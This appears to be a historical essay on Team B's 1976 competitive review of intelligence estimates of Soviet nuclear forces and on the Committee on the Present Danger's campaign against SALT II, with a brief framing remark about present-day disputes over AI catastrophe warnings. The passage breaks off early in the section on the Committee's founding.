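# Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger: rival experts in the nuclear debate of the 1970s, and the comparison with AI safety

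## The arms-control experts and their critics before 1976

Team B was a panel of outside experts that the US government convened in 1976 to review the secret evidence behind its intelligence reports on the Soviet Union. The panel concluded that official analysts had underrated Soviet ambitions. That November the Committee on the Present Danger, a private pressure group with some of the same members, began campaigning publicly against détente, the relaxation of US-Soviet tension that Presidents Nixon and Ford had pursued. It also campaigned against SALT II, a planned treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

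Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger both attacked the advice of the arms-control community, a group of scientists, strategists and officials who had argued since the late 1950s that negotiated limits could make nuclear war less likely. Several of the critics had worked at the same institutes and sat on the same committees as the experts they criticized, and by 1976 the argument had gone on for most of a decade. It is relevant today because people with technical credentials now dispute the warnings of researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

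### Deterrence, missiles and estimates

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the other side that the punishment would outweigh the gain. The idea came from criminology. According to Wilson (2025), the English criminologist T.B.L. Baker coined the noun in the 1850s for the effect of punishment on people tempted to commit crimes. After Hiroshima, deterrence became central to military thought. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces, until then to win wars, must now be to avert them. William Borden, in a book of the same year, thought that countries could fight and win nuclear wars, and that each side would spare the other's cities and aim at its military bases, which strategists call counterforce targeting. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, treats Brodie and Borden as forerunners of the rival schools that followed.

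By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. It holds only as long as enough weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. A country that might lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, which gives a rival that knows this a reason to fire even earlier.

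An invention of the 1960s, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), threatened that balance. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target, which, at least in theory, gave an advantage to the side that struck first. Suppose two countries each keep 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and any warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys about 800 silos but has no missiles left, while the other country has about 200. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can send two at every silo by firing only 200 missiles. About 40 silos survive, and the attacker still has 800 missiles.

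The number of warheads a missile can carry depends on its throw-weight, the payload it can propel over intercontinental distances. Soviet missiles had the advantage in throw-weight. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defence official Paul Nitze, gives the length of the Soviet SS-9 as about 32 metres, compared with 18 for the American Minuteman III. The SS-18, which followed in 1975, carried ten independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), compared with three on the Minuteman III.

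American officials learned about Soviet nuclear weapons largely through National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies. One series, NIE 11-3/8, covered Soviet strategic nuclear forces. These estimates gave the president, the Pentagon's planners and the treaty negotiators a common account of what the Soviets had and what they would probably build. By 1970 the account of existing forces had become fairly reliable, because satellites could photograph missile silos. But the photographs could not show how many warheads each missile carried, what Soviet leaders meant to do with their forces, or when they would stop adding to them.

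### How the arms-control community formed

Adler treats the arms controllers as an example of what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of people with an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members may come from different professions, but they share beliefs about what is good for human welfare, beliefs about cause and effect in their field, standards for telling sound knowledge from unsound, and a policy project. The policy project distinguishes such a community from an academic discipline, whose members need not want the government to do anything in particular.

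Much of the arms controllers' causal theory came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician there, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases, and later did the same for missiles. The results alarmed his colleagues. In his 1958 RAND essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he warned that deterrence "is not automatic". He argued that a large arsenal deters nobody if the enemy can destroy it on the ground, so counting each side's bombers and missiles does not show whether deterrence will work.

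From the same premise, that vulnerable weapons tempt both sides to shoot first, the economist Thomas Schelling further concluded that each side gains when the other's weapons are safe as well as its own. Two governments that distrust each other completely could therefore have a common interest in certain limits on arms. Schelling called this goal stability. It required much less of the superpowers than disarmament did, because both could keep enough weapons to destroy each other.

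After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Eisenhower brought leading scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, describes how physicists on the committee, such as Hans Bethe and I.I. Rabi, used their access to press for a ban on nuclear tests, and how another member, Jerome Wiesner, helped secure the partial ban of 1963. Wiesner had been staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of how to protect the country from nuclear attack. The work convinced him that no defence effort, however large, could protect the population in an all-out war. Nitze helped write the same study's report but came away wanting larger forces and more shelters, which shows how little the later division owed to differences in information.

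Joseph Rotblat, a British physicist who had objected to continuing work on the atomic bomb once Germany was beaten, founded the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists could talk outside official channels. From 1960, scholars from Harvard and MIT held seminars on arms control in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where physicists argued with economists and political scientists. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out, which was unprecedented for such a specialised work. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

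Adler calls the arms-control community a collection of factions that found common ground against shared rivals, and notes that many of its scientists would have preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Its members thought of themselves as reformers, but the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that they protected the existing military order and shut out more radical change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025).

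### From stability theory to the ABM Treaty

The theory departed furthest from common sense on defence. The arms controllers reasoned that both countries would be safer if both left their cities open to attack. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads, and a country that could shield its cities with one might dare to strike first and then absorb a weakened retaliation. Its rival would foresee this and build more missiles to be sure of getting through. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg as saying that most senior officers found such ideas "odd", since they seemed to imply that the United States should neither aim at Soviet missiles nor protect its own people.

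Soviet planners at first showed no interest either. In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what looked like an ABM missile, Galosh, and the Soviet Union built a system of these interceptors around Moscow. American scientists kept making the case to their Soviet colleagues. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann brought a paper on missile defence and the arms race to the Pugwash conference of early 1964 in Udaipur, India, and a Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took up the argument and spoke of an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side built weapons in response to the other's.

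The two governments signed their agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, limited each side to two defensive sites. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. On land, the United States kept roughly 1,050 and the Soviet Union about 1,620. The basic ceilings for submarine launchers were 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, though either side could have more if it scrapped older launchers. The agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so it did not restrict MIRVs.

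Adler regards the ABM Treaty as the community's great success. In his account, a national group of experts worked out a theory, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and the idea then spread to Moscow and became a treaty. But he also notes that Soviet leaders feared the American lead in technology, wanted formal recognition as equals and hoped to save money for the civilian economy. They would have had these reasons to want a treaty even if no Soviet official had accepted Schelling's logic.

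Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that American motives were just as mixed. Nixon wanted a visible success while the Vietnam War dragged on, and he doubted that Congress would pay for new weapons to match the Soviet build-up. He privately shared many of his critics' misgivings, but he used the arms controllers' language in public, telling Congress that the accords reduced fear by reducing its causes. His administration meanwhile pressed on with MIRVs, a new submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. If the theory of stability had governed the talks, limiting MIRVs should have been the first priority. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had worked out the main terms of the Interim Agreement through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador. In December 1974 he admitted that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

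So the experts supplied a design for the treaty and the arguments for it, while the timing and much of the political will came from elsewhere. Critics could still hold the experts responsible for the bargain, even though its terms on offensive weapons met hardly any of the experts' own criteria.

### The missile-defence fight of 1969

The critics had established themselves by 1969, three years before the treaties. President Johnson had planned a light missile defense, Sentinel, with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. In 1969 Nixon proposed using the same interceptors and radars mainly to guard Minuteman silos, and renamed the system Safeguard. He also meant it as a bargaining chip for SALT. The Senate had to approve the money, and for the first time people who had advised presidents on weapons made a sustained public attack on the technical case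 for a major one.

Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence, or consulted for the government part-time, opposed the ABM system. Wiesner and the lawyer Abram Chayes edited a book against it, and Kahn and others answered with one called *Why ABM?* The political scientist Michael Brenner, whom Adler cites, thought the witnesses who opposed the system before Congress had done their work well. In his view, they separated the questions that science could settle from those that called for judgment, and so discredited the old assumption that more arms meant more security. Kahn's figure could also mean that the scientific establishment had taken a side in the dispute and that the public was hearing only that side.

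Nitze took the second view. With Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, he set up the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy to lobby for Safeguard, and he recruited young protégés of Wohlstetter, including Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz. He attributed the strength of the campaign against the system to disgust with the Vietnam War and a wish that security problems would go away. Safeguard survived by a single vote in August 1969. A small committee with a few interns had shown that the arms controllers could lose a vote despite their near-monopoly of scientific prestige. Perle then joined the staff of Senator Henry Jackson, who in 1972 attached to the Interim Agreement a demand that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

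The scientists were punished for their opposition. Bridger recounts that after several White House advisers spoke publicly against Safeguard and a planned supersonic airliner, Nixon dismantled the advisory system that Eisenhower had built. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was also purged after the 1972 election. The arms-control community thus lost much of its place inside the government well before Team B met, even though Nixon had recently signed the treaty it most favoured.

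The two camps were not yet clearly divided over that treaty. Nitze joined the SALT delegation as the Pentagon's representative, helped to draft the ABM agreement and thought it a modest gain. He objected instead to the Interim Agreement, because it slowed the arms race without reducing the Soviet force of large missiles, and he feared it would lull Congress into thinking the contest was over.

### Two readings of the arms race

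While preparing for SALT in 1969, Nitze read an intelligence estimate predicting that the Soviet Union would stop its nuclear buildup once it had caught up with the United States. He asked the intelligence officer Daniel Graham what evidence supported it. By Nitze's later account, there was none, and the forecast rested on "guesswork and hope". He attributed the error to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons as one's own side does. The Soviet Union had suffered enormous losses in the Second World War and its leaders had dug shelters under Moscow, and he thought they were preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war.

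Nitze's remedy was to have the Pentagon assemble a "Red Team" that would try to think like the Soviet delegation. The team predicted that Moscow would treat the talks as one more front in the Cold War. Nitze had expected this and had arranged for a friend to lead the team, so its agreement with him is weak evidence. *America's Cold Warrior* makes the sharper criticism that he never considered that the Soviets, in seeking superiority, might be behaving just as Americans had. By 1974 he was himself assuming that Soviet leaders would interpret American budget troubles as an American in their place would.

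Wohlstetter used statistics to support the complaint about estimates. In articles published in 1974, he compared official American forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and argued that the forecasts had repeatedly been too low. Most educated people believed that Washington habitually exaggerated the threat, built too much in response and so drove Moscow to build more. They had some reason to think the threat was exaggerated, since officials in the late 1950s had predicted a Soviet lead in missiles that never appeared. Wohlstetter also used figures on American nuclear forces and defence spending to dispute the idea of a spiral. According to Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, Wohlstetter held that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs.

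The charge challenged an assumption behind the arms controllers' case for American restraint, which relied on McNamara's idea of action and reaction. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a research institute hostile to the idea, says its proponents have inferred for decades that if the United States holds back, other nuclear powers will too. If American forecasts were too low, the United States could hardly have been racing against an exaggerated threat. But the undercounting doesn't establish why the Soviets built what they built, or whether they wanted superiority or only a margin of safety. Gray, who shared much of Wohlstetter's outlook, conceded that each superpower watched the other's programmes with almost desperate attention. Wohlstetter did not reject treaties either. A letter in his defence, published by the Arms Control Association, quotes him as favouring a reduction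 by both countries "to equal lower totals".

Paul Warnke put the opposing view in the spring of 1975, in the *Foreign Policy* article "Apes on a Treadmill". Warnke was a lawyer who had been an assistant secretary of defence under Johnson, when Nitze was the department's deputy secretary. He argued that the Soviet Union was imitating the United States, the only other superpower. He also argued that formal talks had made things worse, because each side started new weapons to have something to trade. He therefore proposed "a policy of restraint, while calling for matching restraint from the Soviet Union". The United States would halt work on the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine for six months and see how Moscow responded.

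The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Warnke Nomination* (1977), the record of his later confirmation hearing, contains both his defence of the idea and the best objections to it. The idea had precedents. Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere, and a test-ban treaty followed within about two months. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a convention against them followed in 1972. Senator Jacob Javits asked about lead times, since a weapon takes years to build and a pause that Moscow did not match could leave a dangerous gap. Warnke answered that he would propose such steps only where there was time to recover. A harder objection appeared in a hostile memorandum. In a 1972 debate with Senator James Buckley, Warnke had said that even a large nuclear lead, short of a monopoly, could not decide a political confrontation. If so,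 it was unclear why each new American weapon should be so destabilising.

The record of the same hearing includes 1968 testimony by John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, that does not fit a simple theory of action and reaction. Foster told senators that the MIRV programme was insurance against what the Soviets might do, not a response to anything they had done. This fits Warnke's picture of the United States setting the pace, but it also suggests that a Soviet pause would not have stopped the American programme, and that an American pause might have had as little effect in Moscow.

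Nitze resigned from the SALT delegation in 1974 and set out his position that winter in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*. He agreed with Schelling about the aim. He ranked crisis stability first among the American objectives in SALT, meaning a balance that gives neither side a reason to shoot first in an emergency, and he compared its absence to the mobilisations of 1914. He also sketched an ideal treaty, under which both countries would scrap their land-based missiles and build thousands of tiny ones, each with a throw-weight of at most 200 pounds, too little to destroy more than one silo.

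Nitze did not expect the Soviets to accept anything of the kind. They judged events by what they called the correlation of forces, the sum of military, economic, political and psychological advantages, and they believed it was moving their way. He thought they would have no reason to bargain for mutual gain until that trend changed. If talks could not secure equality and stability, he wanted the United States to enlarge its own programmes. He feared a Soviet attack less than the knowledge that one might succeed, and he developed this idea into the first-strike case that *The Nitze Scenario*, a later chapter of his biography, describes. *America's Cold Warrior* finds the programme circular, because Nitze wanted overwhelming strength to get a treaty that was meant to restore American strength.

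| | Warnke, 1975 | Nitze, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Why Moscow builds | It copies the United States | It expects the balance of power to keep moving its way |
| What formal talks have done | Encouraged new weapons as bargaining counters | Produced unequal limits through poor negotiation |
| What Washington should do first | Pause selected programmes and ask for a matching pause | Build up until Moscow has a reason to bargain |
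| What would count against the view | A pause that Moscow ignores | Soviet restraint without American pressure |

Warnke's pause would have tested the disagreement at little risk, but the Ford administration did not try it, so both sides had to rely on forecasts. Every year, intelligence analysts had to predict in the NIEs whether the Soviet Union would level off or keep building, and Wohlstetter had just given the NIEs' critics a reason to demand a second opinion.

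## How the Team B exercise was set up, run and leaked

The demand for a second opinion reached President Ford through the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel of private citizens who reviewed the work of the intelligence agencies. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller and John Foster, the former Pentagon research chief who had defended the MIRV programme before the Senate in 1968. The board met Ford and Kissinger in the Cabinet Room on 8 August 1975, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), and its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed the president a letter. Kissinger had warned Ford that morning that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", according to the notes to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, though he thought the estimates could be better.

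### From Anderson's letter to Bush's consent

Anderson (1975), in *Letter to Mr. President From George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, called the 1974 estimate of Soviet strategic forces "seriously misleading" and complacent. The estimators had written that for the next ten years the Soviets were extremely unlikely to think they could prevent a devastating American retaliation. Anderson thought the evidence for this was conflicting and often flimsy. He singled out three technical questions: how accurate Soviet missiles were, whether American missile submarines would stay hidden, and whether American bombers could get through Soviet air defences at low altitude.

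On missile accuracy, he objected that the estimators had averaged the best and worst cases when the data could support either. Choosing the worse case, he wrote, would mean an almost tenfold increase in explosive effect on the target. Accuracy matters because blast weakens quickly with distance. Halving a warhead's average miss increases its effect on a buried silo about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, so a tenfold increase corresponds to cutting the miss to a little under half. A modest disagreement about guidance systems could therefore determine whether the Minuteman force looked safe. His case on submarines was weaker because it rested largely on what American intelligence might be missing.

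Anderson mainly proposed that separate teams analyse the most critical questions in competition with each other. He also suggested asking the agencies to make their best case that the country faced a serious problem, and then their best case that it did not. In the exercise that followed, outsiders were asked to argue only that the danger was greater.

In *Breaking the ONE*, Pulcini traces the fight over the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) back to the mid-1960s, when Soviet missile numbers began to exceed the forecasts. In 1966 a State Department official proposed asking a group that included outsiders to reconsider Soviet intentions before the government decided on missile defence. A White House staff member dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel". In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted the estimators to say that the Soviet SS-9 carried MIRVs, which would have helped to justify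 the Safeguard missile defence system. The estimators refused, but they put more dissenting opinions in the footnotes. After William Colby became Director of Central Intelligence in 1973, he abolished the Office of National Estimates, which had written the NIEs. Pulcini suggests that he may have been trying to prevent a harsher reorganisation by the White House.

The critics tried again two years later, and this time Colby resisted. In September 1975 Kissinger's office sent him a draft presidential order for a trial run on two subjects, missile accuracy and anti-submarine warfare. Colby replied to Ford in a letter on 21 November. Carver (1975) circulated the letter, in *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*, to the heads of the other intelligence agencies, who had unanimously endorsed a draft of it. Colby denied that the 1974 estimate was complacent, since it described Soviet forces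 that were steadily improving and would continue to improve even under a new treaty. He found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could do better than agencies that already had all the information and consulted outside specialists.

Colby also argued that an intelligence service must both warn its readers of what the Soviets might do and say how likely each possibility is, including which weapons the Soviets probably will not have by a given date. He thought an independent group could certainly produce a sharply drawn set of alarming scenarios, but that this would be only half of the task.

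Colby wrote to the board, asking it to read the new 1975 estimate before deciding anything. Ford had by then decided to replace him, and the letter refers to talks with "those of my successor". On 4 December CIA officials held a 90-minute session with the board. Their notes, *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), allot about half the session to the board's proposals. The board was not persuaded. A committee of Teller, Foster and the businessman Robert Galvin found weaknesses in the estimate, and in April 1976 the board again proposed a competitive analysis.

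The new director, George H. W. Bush, agreed. George Carver, the CIA official who supervised the estimates, met Galvin in Chicago on 12 May to work out terms. On 19 May the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending, although its count of Soviet weapons had not changed. The news probably made it harder for the agency to resist. A week later Carver drafted the rules for the board to sign and asked Bush for permission to send off what he called "the PFIAB Treaty". Bush wrote "Let her fly!! OK." on the note.

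### The rules and the three panels

*Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, signed by Leo Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson as chairman, sets out twelve rules. The agencies would write their 1976 estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76, as already planned, and the letter calls the people working on it the "A Team". Bush would choose three issues in consultation with the White House, and on each issue a separate "B Team" would write its own assessment from the same secret data and to the same deadline. The two sides would then exchange drafts, meet to defend them, revise them if they wished and write comments on each other's work. The rules state twice that these discussions were not meant to produce compromise or consensus.

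Bush would issue the final estimate as usual and send the B Teams' papers to a few readers in a separate volume. A panel of senior officials who used the estimates would then review the whole experiment.

The rules required members to have expert knowledge and a security clearance, and to have played no part in producing the estimate. The rules did not mention members' opinions. Bush had the formal power to choose the members in consultation with Galvin's committee, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that members of PFIAB took an active role in the selection.

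Two of the three panels took up technical questions from Anderson's letter, missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence. The third studied Soviet strategic objectives, which were not among Anderson's three examples or the two subjects of the trial that Colby had resisted. This changed the nature of the exercise, because better data could in principle settle a question about missile accuracy but not one about Soviet leaders' intentions.

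Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel on objectives, the one that people usually mean by Team B. It had four other members, whom its report calls associates:

- William Van Cleave, a professor and defence analyst
- Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, retired from the Army, whom Nitze had questioned about the estimates in 1969
- Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation
- General John Vogt, retired from the Air Force

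Five advisers worked with them:

- Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow
- Paul Nitze
- Seymour Weiss, another ambassador
- Major General Jasper Welch of the Air Force
- Paul Wolfowitz, who had lobbied for Safeguard under Nitze in 1969 and now worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Welch and Wolfowitz were serving officials, so the panel consisted of outsiders only in the sense that none of them wrote the estimate.

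Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly states that its members were chosen from analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. They were asked to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were "more ambitious and therefore implicitly more threatening to U.S. security" than the official authors believed. If so, they were to explain why the estimates had gone wrong. Cherne's letter had referred to generating possible alternative explanations from fragmentary evidence, which would have allowed a milder reading of Soviet aims as well as a darker one. The Senate committee later concluded that the choice of members had determined the outcome in advance.

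### Twelve weeks of work

Pipes held the first meeting on 18 August 1976. He told the members that PFIAB had given them no fixed definition of their mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. According to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), they agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Officials ordered the panel's working library of documents only after the meeting ended, and the full set was due the following Monday. Several members already knew the estimates from years of reading them in earlier jobs, but the panel agreed on a central finding before it began reviewing the evidence.

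Team B's work was part-time. Pipes offered three days a week through late September, Wolfowitz two and Graham one. Pipes was to write a 20- to 25-page report in the third week of September and send it for criticism to the members, and possibly to Teller, Foster and Albert Wohlstetter. Teller and Foster belonged to the PFIAB committee that had asked for the exercise. Wohlstetter's articles had done much to discredit the estimates in public.

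At the second meeting, on 25 August, Pipes said the panel would reinterpret the data to see whether they supported a different view of the threat, and would criticise the methods behind the NIEs. If they did support a different view, the panel should argue for it as strongly as possible. The members then shared out subjects such as civil defence, mobile missiles and the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber whose range the American and Soviet governments were disputing in the arms talks.

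The minutes of the next meeting, on 8 September, record disagreement. Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt replied that they would rather avoid war, and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons to defend territory. The panel also discussed whether Soviet missiles might fly on a depressed trajectory, a low path that shortens the warning time. Graham thought American intelligence could reasonably expect to detect tests of such a system. Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviets made a practice of hiding important capabilities, and Welch answered that they had little to gain from doing so in this case. Nobody at these meetings seems to have argued that the official estimate was broadly right.

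The three panels compared notes the next day. Roland Herbst, speaking for the accuracy panel, said it had no data on the quality of the guidance systems in the SS-18 and SS-19, the two missiles that worried Anderson most, but believed Soviet instruments were better than the NIE indicated. Charles Lerch and Jim Drake of the air-defence panel said there was more material than they could evaluate in the time, and more than even the intelligence agencies had thoroughly analysed. Drake still suggested that Soviet defences could probably cut an attacking bomber force to 10 or 15 per cent of its original size.

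Team B also heard from outside briefers, including Sherman Kent, the longtime head of the old Office of National Estimates; Andrew Marshall, who had pressed for a review of the estimates while on Kissinger's staff; and Major General George Keegan, the Air Force's chief of intelligence.

The finished report is 55 pages long. The CIA's list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates it 1 December 1976. The first part attacks the assumptions behind the NIEs, above all mirror-imaging. The second consists of ten papers on particular Soviet programmes, and the third presents the panel's own view that the Soviet Union sought worldwide dominance and the ability to win a nuclear war. An annex traces how the NIEs treated Soviet nuclear forces from 1962 to 1975. The panel admitted that it had worked "in some haste", with twelve weeks, or less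 for some members, to absorb the material and write. It called this time clearly insufficient and the result flawed, but stood by its criticisms.

Under the rules, the panel was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 NIE, but the Senate committee found that it spent much of its effort on much earlier ones. Pipes and his colleagues defended covering the earlier estimates by arguing that the same errors had survived changes of staff, and that they could show this only by following the estimates over many years.

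### The confrontations

Once the panels had written their drafts, they formally met the official side three times. The official side, known as the "A Team", was not a matching group with an opposing view. The agencies had begun the 1976 estimate before anyone recruited a B Team, and the estimate covered far more subjects than the B Team did. The people writing it disagreed about Soviet aims. In a separate opinion attached to the Senate report, Senator Gary Hart pointed out that the Defense Department had more people working on the estimate than either the CIA or the State Department.

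The meetings on the technical questions went well. The Senate committee found that both sides had been willing to compromise, and thought the accuracy and air-defence panels had clearly contributed something. The meeting on Soviet objectives was more heated and settled less. The agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to argue with generals, ambassadors and a Harvard professor, and the committee blamed the agencies for the mismatch. The rules had called for a debate between "peers equally well versed in the technical details". The junior analysts may have met that standard, but technical knowledge helped little in an argument about what Soviet leaders believed.

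The teams then revised their drafts as they saw fit and presented their cases to the National Foreign Intelligence Board, the agency heads who approved the estimates. Bush's final estimate is dated 21 December.

Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues gave PFIAB separate advice in *Recommendations of Team "B"*. They proposed repeating the procedure with a different team each time, perhaps every second year at first. Each new team's report would go straight to the president and the secretaries of state and defence, and the agencies could criticise it afterwards but not revise it. Team B also wanted an official in the president's office to guard the estimates against institutional bias, although it accepted that nobody could keep policy pressure out altogether.

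### The leaks

Team B's members wanted more people to read their top secret report. On 2 December Pipes, Graham, Nitze, Wolfe and Wolfowitz met to discuss how to arrange this. Pipes read them a memorandum in which the CIA official Richard Lehman refused to declassify the report. Pipes said he would ask PFIAB to circulate it as widely as possible, and if that failed the members could meet again to consider other ways, such as publishing articles on the same subject without secret material. He also raised the Freedom of Information Act, which Graham thought unrealistic. Nitze proposed writing separate papers at a lower level of secrecy. Wolfowitz noted that the report's third part, on Soviet objectives, contained nothing classified, and suggested publishing it by itself.

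The minutes show that the panel had a motive to seek publicity, but they are poor evidence that its members leaked anything. Every method of publicity the members discussed was legal, and Wolfowitz argued for openness because he feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team.

Details had already reached the press several times during the exercise, against the instructions of both Bush and Cherne. The best-known story appeared in the *New York Times* on 26 December, five days after the date on the estimate, and included the claim that Team B's challenge had turned the NIE "around 180 degrees". The Senate committee called the press accounts garbled and one-sided, and said that nobody had determined who was responsible. Hart was less cautious and described a "Pro-B Team leak", which he considered one of a series of disclosures meant to win support for new weapons.

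*SSCI Statement on A/B Team Exercise* (Stoertz, 1978) reproduces the memorandum that Bush attached to the estimate. Bush still thought the experiment was worthwhile, but the selective leaks deeply concerned him, especially those about the conclusions of the panel on objectives. Newspapers were reporting that pressure from Team B had shaped the official judgments, and Bush wrote that there was "no truth to such allegations".

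### Whether Team B changed the estimate

Bush wrote that the outsiders' views "did have some effect", but that if the estimate was starker than before, earlier estimates had also grown starker as evidence of Soviet programmes accumulated. The Senate committee flatly rejected the claim of a 180-degree turn, but the political scientist Joshua Rovner finds that Team B strongly influenced the estimate. Bush had an interest in describing the effect as real but small, since he had approved the experiment and was also responsible for the estimate's independence.

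The 1975 estimate supports part of his account. The CIA included the estimate's key judgments in *The President's Daily Brief* (1975) on 24 November, nine months before Pipes held his first meeting. The agencies judged that new Soviet missiles were more accurate and powerful than they had expected, and would probably pose a major threat to Minuteman silos in the early 1980s, somewhat sooner than the 1974 estimate had forecast. They also thought the Soviets probably wanted visible advantages over the United States and a better capability to fight a nuclear war.

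In the official text, the intelligence agencies stopped short of saying that Moscow was seeking superiority. They wrote that the "scope and vigor" of Soviet programmes raised "the elusive question" of whether it was. In a footnote, the Air Force's intelligence chief answered that there was "little reasonable doubt" of it. A year later Team B used both phrases in one sentence, writing that the "scope and vigor of Soviet strategic programs leave little reasonable doubt" that Soviet leaders wanted all the superiority they could get. Minutes of the United States Intelligence Board from November 1975 list Keegan, one of Team B's briefers, as the Air Force member. The shared wording may be a coincidence, since official documents often use similar phrases, but someone inside the intelligence agencies clearly supported the panel's central claim before any outsider arrived.

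The best evidence of an effect is how a new estimate treated that minority view. In January 1977 Bush sent out NIE 11-4-77, which was devoted entirely to Soviet objectives. In his covering note, *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, he explained that work on the 1976 estimate had revealed a wide range of views within the agencies on a question with very little hard evidence. The new estimate therefore presented two lines of argument side by side, without saying which agency held which.

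| | Official estimate, November 1975 | Team B, December 1976 | Official estimate, January 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Soviet leaders seek superiority? | They probably seek visible advantages; the Air Force says superiority, in a footnote | Yes, as much as they can get | They seek advantage; the agencies split over whether they think decisive superiority is attainable |
| Why do they keep building? | Defensive prudence, war-fighting doctrine, rivalry, worst-case fears and internal politics | To be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and to coerce others without one | To support political aims and to be able to fight, survive and win; also from fear of falling behind |
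| Will they take greater risks? | No firm answer | Yes, and there are signs of it already | One side expects growing confidence; the other expects slow and cautious testing |

The darker reading, previously in a footnote, now had equal standing with the more moderate one. All the agencies now also agreed that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction, though they thought Moscow recognised mutual deterrence as a fact that would be very hard to change. This was a considerable shift, but far from a reversal. Team B was probably one cause. Comparing the 1977 paper with the annual series cannot show how much Team B contributed, because the paper had a wider subject and the agencies had been moving in the same direction for at least a year.

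The review that the experiment's rules had promised did not take place on schedule. The CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977), a one-page memorandum of 12 January, shows that the official analysts were still writing their comments on Team B's report and that nobody had yet convened the panel of senior officials. Ford left office eight days later, and President Carter later abolished PFIAB. The Senate committee published its findings on the case in February 1978, but it examined only the procedure and did not try to decide which team was right about the Soviet Union.

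## How the Committee on the Present Danger campaigned against SALT II

In December 1976 the members of Team B were looking for lawful ways to put their views before the public. Some already belonged to an organisation with that purpose, the Committee on the Present Danger, which Paul Nitze, Eugene Rostow and their colleagues had introduced at a press conference in Washington on 11 November. Rostow was a Yale law professor who had been an under secretary of state in the Johnson administration. The Committee's members were counter-experts, people whose credentials matched those of the arms-control community and who organised to contest its advice. Over the next three years they campaigned against the SALT II treaty that President Carter was negotiating.

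### Founding and launch

The founders borrowed the name from a group that James Conant, the president of Harvard, helped set up in December 1950, during the Korean War. The earlier group wanted American troops in Western Europe and compulsory military service for all young men. Its members testified to Congress and gave radio lectures that more than 500 stations carried, according to *Will It Be a Cold War Redux* (Gupta, 2021). The Senate approved four divisions for Europe, about 100,000 men, but Congress never enacted universal service. The group dissolved after Eisenhower gave several of its leaders posts.

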